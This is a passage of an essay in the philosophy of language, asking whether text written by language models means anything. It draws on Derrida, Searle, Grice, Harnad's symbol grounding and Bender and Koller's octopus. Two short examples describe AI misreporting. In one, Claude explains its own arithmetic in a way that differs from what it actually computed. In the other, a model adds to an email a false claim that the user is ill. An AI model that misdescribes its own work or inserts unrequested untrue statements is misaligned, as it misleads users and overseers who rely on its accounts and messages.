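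The study matched its groups for comprehension, so it shows what deaf readers can achieve rather than what is typical. According to *Neural networks mediating sentence reading in the deaf*, deaf readers in the United States reach only a fourth-grade level on average, roughly that of a nine- or ten-year-old. Researchers disagree about how much deaf readers rely on knowledge of speech sounds. Some deaf readers have useful hearing, and others learn about sounds through speech training or lip-reading.

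Hearing children can sound out words to connect print to a language they already speak, which explains the low average better than the idea that written words lose their meaning without sound. Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign fluently, so they may start to read before they have a full command of any language. They then have two problems, unfamiliar sounds and too little early language, and we can't tell from the average how much each contributes.

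### A loss about utterances, with a few exceptions

Someone who reads "I never said she stole it" in an old letter may never learn which word the writer would have stressed, but will still understand what *stole* means. Most of the information missing from text concerns what a speaker meant to suggest on a particular occasion, or how the speaker felt.

Some words are harder to separate from their intonation. *Really* can express doubt, interest or delight, and *oh* means little until we hear how someone says it. Other words have a sound that seems to suit their meaning, which is called sound symbolism. Saussure considered it marginal. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) cites evidence that even models trained only on text pick up some of these links.

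Missing prosody could also mislead a model about ordinary words, though repeated clues across a large collection of texts can make up for it. People write "Great, another flat tyre" without marking the sarcasm, so a model might learn that *great* is a word for misfortunes. But the flat tyre usually shows that something is wrong, and the model also sees many sincere uses of *great*.

For words that name sounds, such as *squeak* and *falsetto*, a text-only model lacks contact with the world rather than speech. It has never heard a squeak, but a model trained on recordings of ordinary conversations about mice hasn't either, because it lacks the same contact.

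## Does a text need a speaker who means it?

A text can make sense even if nobody means anything by it, as long as it is in a language that people use to mean things. The sentences a language model writes are therefore meaningful in the same way as any English sentence. It is much less clear whether the model means anything by them, and giving it a voice would not settle that.

### Plato's complaint about writing

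Part of the traditional case for speech is that the speaker is there. If a friend says "meet me at the bank", you can ask which bank, and she can answer because she knows what she meant. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates complains that written words seem intelligent but give a reader who questions them the same answer every time. He adds that they need their "father", the author, to help them when people misread them.

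Socrates treats answering questions and knowing what one meant as a single ability, but chatbots may be able to do the first without the second. A chatbot asked to explain its last reply will give an explanation, but it may have made it up on the spot. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. They had found that one pathway inside the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. People also misdescribe how they think, so Claude may still have had something in mind, but its explanation is weaker evidence of that than the friend's answer about the bank.

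Some chatbots now answer questions aloud, but anyone who doubted that a typed chatbot meant what it wrote will have the same doubt about a talking one. The doubt is about whatever produces the words and has little to do with the difference between speech and writing.

### Derrida's argument from absence

Derrida's lecture *Signature, Event, Context* (1971) starts from the familiar idea that people write to reach someone who is absent. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condillac thought writing carried thoughts further than the voice can, without changing them. Derrida thinks this account underrates the absence. He argues that a letter must stay readable to count as writing, even if its addressee dies before it arrives, and even if its author is dead or never fully meant it.

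Derrida gives the example of a cipher that only two people know. He argues that a note in the cipher is still writing if both die, because ciphers work by repeating marks according to a code, and a third person could in principle recognise the repetitions. He calls this repeatability "iterability". It also lets a sign move to a new context, which may change what the sign does. "The green is either" makes no sense as a statement, but it works as an example of bad grammar.

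The same is true of speech. Listeners recognise "The sky is blue" in many voices and accents. They understand it even when they can't see the sky, or when the speaker is mistaken or lying. Derrida concludes that the speaker's presence can't be what turns sounds into signs, because the sounds can work as signs without it.

Derrida then turns to J. L. Austin, a British philosopher who studied performatives, utterances such as "I name this ship" that do something instead of describing it. Austin set aside performatives spoken by an actor on stage, calling them "parasitic" on normal use. Derrida replies that wedding vows work only because the couple repeat a formula that other people recognise, which is also why an actor can say them. Similarly, a bank accepts a signature because it looks like the customer's earlier ones, which also makes it possible to forge. Derrida ends the lecture by printing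 his own signature and remarking that he is counterfeiting it.

### Searle's reply and Derrida's answer

The American philosopher John Searle, who had developed Austin's theory further, replied in 1977. He declined to have it reprinted in *Limited Inc*, so the book gives an editor's summary of his reply with many quotations.

Searle's main charge is that Derrida confuses iterability with permanence. All words, spoken or written, can be repeated, but we can read dead authors because writing lasts. Searle also denies that an author's death removes the intention from the text. He imagines a sentence in which a dead author reports leaving London for Oxford on 20 September 1793. Understanding it still means recognising that the author intended to state this. Readers can ignore the author and treat the sentence as a piece of English, but Searle says intention is still involved, because a meaningful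 sentence is a "standing possibility" of somebody using it to say something. He adds that writing doesn't require anyone to be absent. People write shopping lists for themselves and pass notes to the person beside them at a concert.

Derrida's answer is about eighty pages long, and much of it is joking. Because Searle had thanked two people for discussing the subject with him, Derrida treats the reply as the work of a company and calls its author "Sarl", the French abbreviation for a limited company. He also makes serious points. He says he never relied on permanence, since a spoken word is repeatable too, although its sound fades at once. He had said only that absence is always possible, not that it always happens. People write the shopping list because they expect to have forgotten in the shop what they are thinking of now. The note at the concert works because the neighbour can read it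 without further help from the writer. Derrida had also kept a role for intention, writing that it "will have its place" but would no longer govern everything an utterance does.

Searle misreads Derrida. He asks what separates writing from speech, but Derrida had argued that they share the features in question. *Derrida/Searle*, a review of a book on the dispute, makes the same objection to Searle. But Derrida also claims that no intention is ever fully present in a mark, because a mark can always work without one. That doesn't follow. Any signature could be a forgery, but this doesn't make the genuine ones partly forged. His stronger point is that speakers don't control the history of the words they use, so their words can convey more than they intended. Searle could accept this and keep most of his position.

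Any particular sentence might work without an intention behind it, but it doesn't follow that all of them could. People could hardly have a language if nobody ever meant anything. Similarly, any particular signature might be forged, but if all of them were, banks would stop accepting signatures and forgery would be pointless.

Iterability shows that a text can be meaningful when its author is absent, dead or thinking about something else, but not whether its producer understood it. A medieval scribe who knew no Greek could copy a page of Aristotle letter by letter, and a reader of Greek could learn from the copy. The page would look the same if the scribe had understood every word. Searle's later thought experiment, the Chinese Room, also involves a producer who does not understand the text he produces.

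### What speakers mean and what sentences mean

The British philosopher Paul Grice, in a paper of 1957, separated what a speaker means from what the words mean. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends three things:

1. The hearer will respond in some way, for example by believing that it is raining.
2. The hearer will recognise that the speaker intends this.
3. The hearer will respond at least partly because of recognising it.

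Grice explains the third condition with the example of a jealous husband. The husband would learn of his wife embracing another man from a photograph even if he found it in the street, but he would learn of it from a drawing only if he realised that the artist was trying to tell him something. So by Grice's definition, the artist means something by the drawing, but someone who leaves the photograph for the husband to find needn't mean anything by it.

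A sentence's meaning depends on the conventions of its language and can differ from what the speaker means. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The sentences are praise, but the teacher means that the student is no good at philosophy. If a language model drafted the same letter, the sentences would still be praise, but the letter would be an insult only if someone intended it as one. A teacher who saw how the letter would read and signed it anyway would be insulting the student, even though the model wrote it.

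A parrot that squawks "Close the window" has produced an English sentence, and a visitor may even close the window, but the parrot doesn't mean that the window should be closed. It may want a nut and have learned that noise brings nuts. That is an intention of a kind, but it can succeed without the listener recognising it. Some trained parrots do better. Irene Pepperberg's African grey, Alex, could name an object's colour or shape, depending on the question. Most of what a language model writes also differs from the squawk, because it consists of new sentences rather than repeated ones.

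### Marks left by waves

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels set a harder test in *Against Theory* (1982), which the essay *Against Theory, now with bots!* defends. Someone walking on a beach finds a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand. Then a wave leaves the next stanza below it. The walker can suppose that some agent is writing, perhaps the living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or conclude that the marks are an accident. Knapp and Michaels say that accidental marks would only resemble words, since they hold that "there is no such thing as intentionless language."

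The critic Toril Moi objects that the walker sees at once that the marks are words, and can't unsee it. *Against Theory, now with bots!* answers that anyone who reads the marks has already treated them as intended. That seems wrong. Suppose the wave leaves the sentence "High tide at four". The walker can be certain that nobody wrote it and still know what it says, since she can translate it into French or check it against the tide tables. But because the sentence appeared by accident, she has no reason to rely on it.

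Knapp and Michaels could reply that the marks only resemble English, as a cloud can resemble a horse. But a word is less like a horse than like the knight in Saussure's chess example. A pebble becomes a knight only when someone puts it on the board, and perhaps marks in the sand become a sentence only when someone reads them as English. Whether or not the marks need a reader, the English language has to exist first, and people made it by using words to mean things.

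Neither of the walker's explanations fits a model's output. A model writes English because it was trained on what English speakers wrote, so the resemblance isn't a coincidence, as it is with wave marks. If a model with access to tide tables writes "High tide at four", a bather has good reason to move her towel, just as she would if a tide clock showed it. She can rely on the sentence whether or not the model meant to tell her anything.

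### Three views of what a model writes

On one view, a model's output has no meaning because the model has no communicative intent. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, made this view famous. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* quotes Bender and colleagues' claim that people "have communicative intents which they use language to convey", and answers that the models' success favours theories on which meaning is collective. Both sides can be partly right, because collective conventions explain why a model's sentence about tides is about tides but don't supply a speaker who insinuates, promises or lies.

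Others hold that readers make a text's meaning. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, draw this view from *The Death of the Author*, a 1960s essay by the French critic Roland Barthes, who wrote that "a text's unity lies not in its origin but in its destination." They argue that readers produce a meaning and then project it back onto an author. They also cite Michel Foucault, who thought that modern societies came to need authors to hold someone responsible for a text. Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, says that readers make the meaning of all writing, so a model's text is no more lacking in this respect than a novel. Gunkel also asks ChatGPT what Barthes would have said about language models, aware that it is ironic to ask what an author would have meant.

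This view explains how people get something out of a text that nobody meant. But readers can't make a text mean whatever they like. A tourist who takes the French *sortie* ("exit") to mean "way in" has misread the sign. Barthes's advice about reading is also much weaker than the claim that a text never needed an author. *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), an earlier attack on critics who judge poems by their authors' intentions, grants that a poem's words come "out of a head, not out of a hat".

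*Against Theory, now with bots!* applies the idea to law. It criticises the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover, who argue in *Robotica* (2018) that American free-speech protection should cover what computers produce because the people who receive it find it meaningful and useful. The essay replies that usefulness doesn't make something language. A thermometer, for example, is useful, but nobody thinks it is exercising a right to free speech.

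Models may also have something that functions like intent. Knapp and Michaels treated it as an open question whether computers could have intentions. *Against Theory, now with bots!*, which predates ChatGPT, argues that they still can't, and quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that AI systems did not yet have goals or a capacity for self-criticism. That remark no longer describes what models do. Models trained on long tasks try a fix, check whether it worked, and try something else if it didn't. Claude's planned rhymes are another sign of something like a goal.

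Planning to write *rabbit* is still far from intending a reader to believe something about a rabbit. To mean something in Grice's sense, a model would need to represent what its reader believes and choose its words to change that, expecting the reader to recognize this aim. Researchers could look for such states and alter them, as they did with the rhymes. A positive result would be most plausible in a chatbot with a fairly stable character. A base model will continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well, and it would be odd to credit it with both writers' intentions. Some philosophers would deny that even a positive result showed real intention, because they think intention requires consciousness or having something at stake. That dispute would be about what an intention is, so no experiment on the model's words would settle it.

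### Commands that nobody reads

The view that readers make the meaning is especially hard to apply to text that has no readers. Salvaggio (2026), in *A Text That Signs Itself*, points out that models which operate software write far more than their users see. A four-paragraph reply may follow hundreds of paragraphs of what developers call reasoning. Some of the text consists of tool calls, strings of tokens that a surrounding program, the harness, treats as commands. The model produces the command to send an email as it produces any other text, and the harness then sends the email.

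This is close to one of Austin's performatives, because the words change something by a fixed formula. But naming a ship depends on other people accepting that the right person said the words on the right occasion, so if a drunken guest smashes the bottle a day early, the ship has no new name. By contrast, an email sent by mistake has still been sent. A harness can check whether the model has permission to send it, but it doesn't need to check whether anybody meant it.

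Salvaggio asked Amazon's Alexa to play Billy Joel's song "The Downeaster 'Alexa'". At every chorus, the device paused the music and asked what Salvaggio wanted. Joel was singing about a fishing boat. Austin had set aside words in a performance as a special case, but the device responded to the name as if someone in the room had called it. Iterability made the mistake possible, and a human listener would have avoided it by working out what the singer meant.

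A model's command can take effect without expressing anything the model meant, just as a key opens a lock without meaning "open". *Produced and Abandoned* makes a similar point against Derrida by distinguishing a text's effects from its meaning. The command to send an email has a meaning because engineers decided which string would send one. Bunz (2026), in *on the calculation of meaning or doing words without things*, argues that a model's calculation of meaning is situated in the world quite differently from ours, even when the two look alike. Tool calls narrow that difference in one way, since they let a model's words do things, but they don't settle whether the model means those words.

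The email's recipient will probably think it comes from the user. If the user asked the model to decline an invitation, the user meant to decline, and the recipient is right to read it that way. But if the model adds, to be polite, that the user is ill, the recipient will understand the sentence even though the user never meant to tell her that.

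## What does symbol grounding add, and does Derrida's argument undercut it?

The symbol grounding problem adds the referent, which Saussure left out of his theory of signs, and a test of whether somebody can connect a word with its referent. Derrida's argument doesn't undercut either addition. It does count against the hope that grounding would give words a final meaning, but the best-known solution to the problem doesn't depend on that hope.

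### The Chinese Room

In a 1980 paper, Searle imagined sitting in a room with a supply of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the reply it prescribes, and passes it back. His replies convince the people outside that they are writing to a native speaker. He is doing what a computer would do with the same rules, but he understands neither the questions nor his replies. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

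One objection is that Searle plays only one part of the computer, and a whole can do what none of its parts can. Searle answered that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese either. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2025) presents Searle's view as implying that even cameras and microphones wouldn't help, because their signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols to look up. Müller takes the argument to set the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese even though the part that manipulates the symbols does not.

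The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had attempted something close to this in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Searle was concerned with understanding, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, whereas Harnad asked the narrower question of how symbols inside a machine could have a meaning that doesn't depend on the people who interpret them. He thought this question had an answer.

### The dictionary merry-go-round

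Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese as a second language with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you look up leads to another, and you never find out what any of them means. He considers the task difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts with little more. But those scholars already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world.

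Now suppose you had to learn Chinese from the dictionary as your *first* language. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that a computer program with only symbols is in a similar position. We can interpret its symbols, just as we can read a book, but he calls their meaning "parasitic" because it depends on the meanings in our heads. Defenders of symbolic programs replied that someone only has to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem, and that if every definition in the dictionary were already connected to the world, we would hardly need the words being defined.

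He had in mind a symbol system in a strict sense, a program that combines arbitrary tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. A thermostat isn't one because it doesn't contain the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", even though it behaves as if it followed that rule. Neural networks aren't symbol systems by this definition either, and in 1990 he was counting on them to help solve the problem.

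*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) nevertheless applies the problem to systems that connect their internal representations by statistical association. This extension is reasonable because of what a text-only model learns from, not how it works. The networks Harnad wanted would have learned from sensory input, with feedback about what to call it. A text-only model is also a network, but its training input is much more like the dictionary.

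### From *horse* to *zebra*

Harnad starts from two human abilities that he calls discrimination and identification. People discriminate when they tell one horse from another and judge how alike the two are, and they identify when they recognise that something is a horse rather than a mule.

He proposes that discrimination relies on iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns objects produce on our senses, such as the shapes horses cast on the retina. A system can compare two icons by laying one over the other. But it can't use icons to identify which things are horses, because there are far too many icons and they blend into each other.

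Identifying a horse therefore requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things we might confuse with them. Some categorical representations may be innate, but people must learn most of them from experience. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this learning by adjusting how much weight it gives each feature until it matches the icons to the right names, which can themselves be arbitrary.

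A creature that said "horse" at every horse would still have only a list of labels. For Harnad, the labels become symbols with meanings once the system can combine them into descriptions. Suppose it has learned *horse* and *stripes* from experience. Then it can acquire a third word from a description alone:

*zebra* = *horse* & *stripes*

Someone who had never seen a zebra could use the definition "a horse with stripes" to recognise one at first sight. *Zebra* gets its grounding from *horse* and *stripes*, and Harnad thinks the rest of a language could be built up in the same way. The definition is rough, since it also fits a horse in a striped blanket, but further words can rule that out.

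To pass the proposal's test, a machine must meet the formal definition of a symbol system and also be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Harnad admits that passing wouldn't guarantee what he calls subjective meaning, but he thinks we can't hope to get any closer.

### How many words need grounding?

If *zebra* can get its meaning from two other words, a learner may not need to learn many words from experience. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, 2014) calculates how many she needs by treating a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. She can learn a word from its definition if she knows every word in the definition or can learn the missing ones in the same way. A grounding set is a set of words from which she could learn all the others.

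Here is a dictionary with four entries:

- *horse*: zebra without stripe
- *zebra*: horse with stripe
- *stripe*: line
- *line*: stripe

If we ignore the function words *with* and *without*, as the researchers did, the dictionary contains two loops. *Horse* and *zebra* define each other, and so do *stripe* and *line*. A learner who knows none of the words in a loop can't learn them from the dictionary, so a grounding set must contain at least one word from every loop. Suppose she learns *horse* and *stripe* by seeing horses and stripes. She can then learn *line* and *zebra* from their definitions. No single word would be enough. If she knew only *horse*, she couldn't learn *zebra*, because its definition also uses *stripe*, and if she knew only *stripe*, she could learn only *line*.

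Real dictionaries have vast numbers of overlapping loops. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues first removed every word that no definition used, then the words that only those words had needed, and so on until they could remove no more. They called what remained the kernel. Inside it they searched for the smallest possible grounding sets, or MinSets:

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
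|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain 1.3% to 1.5% of the words analysed. For the two larger dictionaries, the researchers could only approximate the minimum because it is so hard to compute. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners, and their editors meant to define everything with about 2,000 common words. They didn't keep to this, but a few hundred words would have been enough in principle.

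The figures show how few words could break all the loops in principle, not how few a person could really manage with. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word and treated definitions as unordered lists. In the toy dictionary, a learner who didn't know the word *without* would think that a horse was a zebra with stripes. Nobody taught a person 373 words and then handed over the dictionary.

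A dictionary also has a huge number of MinSets, so there is no single list of basic words on which all the rest must depend. Even the toy dictionary has four, since either *horse* or *zebra* can be chosen from one loop and either *stripe* or *line* from the other. The kernel's words tend to be common and learned young, which fits the idea that children ground such words first. But the researchers say these effects are not very big.

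*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) suggests that symbols may get their meanings from other symbols. The toy dictionary shows the difficulty with this idea. If *horse* is read as "tumbler", *zebra* as "mug", *stripe* as "handle" and *line* as "grip", all four definitions are still correct, because a tumbler is a mug without a handle. Nothing in the dictionary makes it about animals rather than crockery. A longer dictionary would rule out this reading, and a library would rule out many more, but a learner who has seen a horse can rule it out at once.

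### A teacher that has never seen a zebra

ChatGPT surprised Harnad too. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), written partly as a dialogue with GPT-4, he guessed that regularities in language that emerge only at a very large scale help the model do so well without sensorimotor grounding. By December 2025, he had a clearer account of what models can and can't do.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. People ground a word directly when they learn which things it applies to by trial and error, with correction when they treat something as the wrong kind of thing. They ground a word indirectly when they learn it from a description whose words they have already grounded. In his view, a language model can do neither. He says it produces convincing answers by "cheating", because it draws on a vast amount of text by people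 who had grounded their words.

Yet Harnad grants that a model can give a grounded learner everything she needs. Suppose a chatbot tells a girl that an okapi is a relative of the giraffe with a brown body and striped legs like a zebra's. If she knows giraffes, legs and stripes, she can go to the zoo and pick out the okapi. The words have to be grounded for her, but they don't have to be grounded for the chatbot, any more than for a printed dictionary.

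So the usefulness of a model's definitions is not evidence that the model is grounded, nor is it evidence against grounding, since a zookeeper could have told the girl the same thing. To find out whether the model is grounded, we have to look at what it can do itself.

Harnad has become stricter since 1990. He now says that a grounded system must be able to act on things, not just receive input from them and name them. His standard is a robot whose verbal and physical abilities are indistinguishable from an ordinary person's. By that standard, a model trained on text and photographs is as ungrounded as one trained only on text.

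The standard seems too high. Someone paralysed from birth can't saddle a horse or stroke one, but if she can look around and ask questions, few people would say that *horse* is a meaningless symbol for her. The word seems to have meaning for her because she can try it out on things and discover that she was wrong. That requires some way of acting, even if only choosing where to look, but much less than an ordinary person's full range of abilities.

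### Five things people call grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding, which people often confuse. For the word *coffee*, they would be:

| Kind | What it connects the word with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing in the world | The drink itself |
| Sensorimotor | Stored perceptions and movements | The smell, and how to lift a full cup |
| Relational | Other words | *Drink*, *bean*, *espresso* |
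| Communicative | What the people in a conversation agree they mean | Settling whether "coffee" includes decaf |
| Epistemic | Stored information | An entry in a database of drinks |

Engineers often use "grounding" in the epistemic sense, as when they say a chatbot's answers are "grounded" in a company's documents. An embedding gives a word a kind of relational grounding, through its relations to other words. Neither kind of grounding is enough to establish whether a word is about anything, because the same question applies to the documents and the other words.

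Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's own solution fails for this reason. Sensorimotor grounding links *coffee* to a stored smell, but that smell is also inside the system, and we still need to know what makes it the smell of coffee. They conclude that only referential grounding solves the problem, and argue that some text-trained models may have such grounding without any senses.

A word can have sensorimotor grounding without referring to anything. A child who has learned *horse* and *horn* from experience could recognise a unicorn if one appeared, so *unicorn* has all the sensorimotor grounding that Harnad gives *zebra*, even though there are no unicorns for it to refer to.

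Still, the objection is a little unfair to Harnad. He wrote that an icon of a horse doesn't mean a horse any more than an image in a camera does, and that its connection with the horse is purely causal. His account relies on that connection and on a history of learning from mistakes. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, these are also the two main ingredients in philosophers' theories of how an inner state comes to represent something. The state must carry information about a thing, as smoke does about fire, and the system must use it for that information. The state must also be capable of being wrong. Evolution or learning can give it a function, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. A child who has learned *horse* by correction and then calls a cow a horse is wrong in this sense. So Harnad's account has most of what referential grounding needs, if we count the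 history of correction as part of it and not just the stored images.

### What the referent adds to Saussure

Saussure's sign has a form and a concept, and grounding adds the thing the sign refers to. Peirce's account of signs already included an object, but Harnad added a test, which is whether someone can pick out the thing a word refers to. Someone could explain exactly how *horse* contrasts with *pony*, *mule* and *donkey* and still be unable to find the horse in a field. She would fail Harnad's test, although it is hard to say what she lacks on Saussure's theory.

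The test can also detect differences in value. A French speaker asked to put everything called *mouton* on one side of a kitchen yard may put the live animal next to the roast. An English speaker asked to do the same with *sheep* would leave the roast where it was, because French uses *mouton* for both the animal and its meat, whereas English calls the meat *mutton*.

Harnad keeps Saussure's principle that names are arbitrary, but he rejects the idea that thought is a shapeless mass before language. On his account, a learner can sort horses from mules before she has a name for either. He treats the sorting as the hard part and now calls learning the name "trivial".

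Contrast still matters. What a learner needs to notice about horses depends on what else she might confuse with them. On an island with no other large animals, four legs and a mane might be enough to identify a horse. If someone brings a donkey ashore, she will have to notice the ears too. This is very like Saussure's theory of value, except that the contrasts are between things she might see rather than between words.

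The test works less well for words that don't name things we can sort, such as *because*, *yesterday* and *seventeen*. Harnad answers that most abstract words are grounded indirectly, through definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues give the example of the German word *Schadenfreude*, which English speakers can learn from "glee at another's misfortune" if they know *glee* from experience. That explanation seems right for *Schadenfreude*, but it is much less clear that it works for *because*, which the researchers would have left out of their dictionaries as a function word.

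### One dictionary, two conclusions

Harnad and Gunkel both use the example of a dictionary but reach opposite conclusions. Harnad argues that going from one definition to another never reaches meaning, and that a theory has to explain how we get beyond definitions. Gunkel, following Derrida, takes the dictionary to illustrate how words ordinarily get their meaning. If so, the complaint that language models only pass from sign to sign "might not be the indictment critics think it is".

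Harnad also had an answer to Gunkel's view that readers make a text's meaning. In *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* (1990), he argues that when we project an interpretation onto a system of symbols, the system reflects it back and seems to confirm it. Someone who takes *horse* in a chatbot's answer to mean horses will find that the next answer makes sense on that reading too. This coherence is impressive, but answers from Searle's room would have it as well. Asking the chatbot to point out the horse in a field would be a better check, because the reader's interpretation can't determine whether it points to the right thing.

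Derrida argues in his discussion of Peirce that no "ground of nonsignification" lies underneath the play of signs. He rules out two things that such a ground might be. One is an "intuition of a present truth", a meaning that a mind could grasp without signs. The other is "insignificance", something that isn't a sign at all.

In his paper, Harnad contrasts the borrowed meanings of a machine's symbols with the meanings in our heads, and says that when we take our own sentences to have meaning, "we know at first hand that that's literally true". This sounds a little like the belief Derrida called logocentrism. If the concepts in our heads also depend on contrasts, and on words we learned from other people, then we can't simply inspect them. People do sometimes use a word for years before they discover they had its meaning wrong.

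Harnad's solution relies on light, retinas and practice, none of which means anything by itself. So he proposes a ground in which signs develop out of things that aren't signs.

Derrida rejects this because, he argues, the icons from which symbols grow are already signs. That may be true of a drawing of a horse in early picture-writing, which people had to recognise as a picture, but not of the pattern a horse casts on a retina, which nobody looks at or reads. It is also hard to see how signs could come only from signs, because the Earth once had no life on it and presumably no signs. Coelho Mollo and Millière report wide agreement among philosophers of cognitive science that an explanation of meaning has to start from states without meaning, because otherwise it would be circular.

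Derrida could reply that he means more by a trace than a mark in a language. He says the trace runs through "all levels of animal organisation" and even includes what philosophers have called non-living. On that reading, a pattern on a retina may well be a trace. But then his argument doesn't rule out Harnad's solution, which becomes a description of how some traces lead to others.

### Are people any better off?

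A follower of Derrida might still say that people are in the same position as a text-only model, because we never have the horse itself in our heads, only nerve signals that we interpret. Gunkel similarly claims in a footnote that images and other media used to train a model are "a kind of writing" too, because a computer stores them in a system of signs. Searle would agree that a camera gives the man in the room only more symbols, but he takes this to show that the machine doesn't understand. On Derrida's view, it would show that nobody gets beyond signs.

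Once the camera's settings and the file format are fixed, the digits in an image file depend on the light that came from the horse. The digits are still conventional, since another format could store the same photograph as a quite different string. But a photograph of a grey horse differs from one of a brown horse, whatever the photographer believes about horses, while the word *horse* is the same for both. Peirce called a sign that depends physically on its object an index, and smoke is the usual example. Gunkel hides this difference by calling both words and photographs "writing".

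The difference isn't absolute. If someone writes in a letter that the horse was grey, this is probably because the horse was grey, so the text depends on the horse too. But it also depends on the writer having noticed the colour, thought it worth mentioning and told the truth.

People can also check a doubtful sign. Suppose a woman walking home at dusk sees a horse through the slats of a fence and takes it for a zebra. She is interpreting what she sees, as Derrida would insist, but she can step to the side and look again. When she does, she sees that the stripes belong to the fence and the animal is a horse. Her second look is also an interpretation and could also be wrong, but it still tests the first because she can't choose what she will see.

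A model also receives trillions of corrections as it learns to predict text, but they concern what people wrote. For centuries, Europeans used "black swan" as an expression for something that didn't exist. A model trained on every European book of 1650 would have learned that there were no black swans, and more training on those books would only have reinforced the error. The mistake was revealed in 1697, when Dutch sailors saw black swans in Western Australia.

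Today's models can give correct information about black swans because later texts recorded the sailors' discovery. Training on text gives a model many such corrections that people made by looking. A model can also find mistakes by comparing texts, as historians do. Some later training goes beyond text. For example, when a program fails to run faster, that result corrects the model whatever anyone has written. People therefore still have an advantage over a text-only model in learning about swans and horses, but the advantage is smaller for anything that somebody has already checked and written down.

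### Correction without a foundation

None of this requires a final foundation for language. Searle made this point against Derrida in a 1983 review of a book on deconstruction. Partisan Review (1984) quotes his argument that Derrida was right that language has no such foundation, but wrong to think anything is lost without one. According to Searle, language needs only that people are constituted so that they "succeed in using it to state truths", give orders, apologise and so on.

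The philosopher Louis Mackey objected in a letter to the New York Review of Books that the difficulties don't go away when we relax our standards. He compared relaxing them to taking the sting out of adultery by adopting a more relative idea of fidelity. Mackey has a point, because Searle says that people succeed in using language but not how. Harnad at least tries to explain how with his account of learning by correction, which doesn't need the certainty that Derrida attacked. In a footnote, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that the meanings of words are always approximate outside mathematics and logic. Harnad likewise describes a learner's categories as provisional, since a confusing new case may always turn up.

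Some systems of signs are better than others, even without a perfect standard to judge them by. A mushroom picker may never arrive at a final definition of *edible*, and her guidebook may explain the word only with other words. But if she eats death caps that she sorted as edible, she will become very ill, and people who survive such mistakes will change how they sort mushrooms. Derrida's argument gives no reason to doubt this, and his remarks in *Limited Inc* about truth and stable contexts suggest that he wouldn't have wanted it to.

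Perception can't correct every mistaken use, however. In 2006, a Massachusetts judge ruled that a burrito wasn't a sandwich, in a dispute over a café's lease that prevented the shopping centre from renting to another sandwich shop. Everyone involved could see and taste a burrito, and a closer look wouldn't have settled the question. The boundary of *sandwich* depends on how people use the word alongside others like *burrito* and *wrap*, which is what Saussure meant by value. For questions like this, corrections come from other speakers, and a text-only model was trained on far more of their writing than the judge had read.

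## Does training on form alone rule out meaning?

Training on form alone doesn't rule out learning what words mean, because what people mean affects what they write. No learner could fully work out certain artificial languages from text, and ordinary text may leave a few questions about our own world unanswered. Neither limit implies that a text-only model will give bad answers, although the best-known argument that such a model can't learn meaning included that prediction.

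### The argument from form

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that if a language model learns from nothing except form, it has "a priori no way to learn meaning" (NLU stands for natural language understanding). Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the vocal tract. A recording of speech is form too, so this argument gives no advantage to models that can hear. It has two premises:

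1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which concerns something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only the expressions.

They conclude that the model can't learn the relation.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, between expressions (E) and communicative intents (I). For example, M might pair "Open the window!" with the wish that somebody open a particular window. Understanding an expression means getting from it to the right intent. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning. We must be able to test a conventional meaning for truth against a model of the world, so C, like M, links expressions to something outside language. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether a language model means anything by its own sentences.

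The first premise is a choice of definition, and someone who thinks meaning consists of relations among words will reject it. But "outside language" is broad here and includes bank accounts, computer files and imaginary worlds. The second premise is true of a base model but not of one later trained on, say, reading tests with marked answers, and Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't apply to such systems.

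### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

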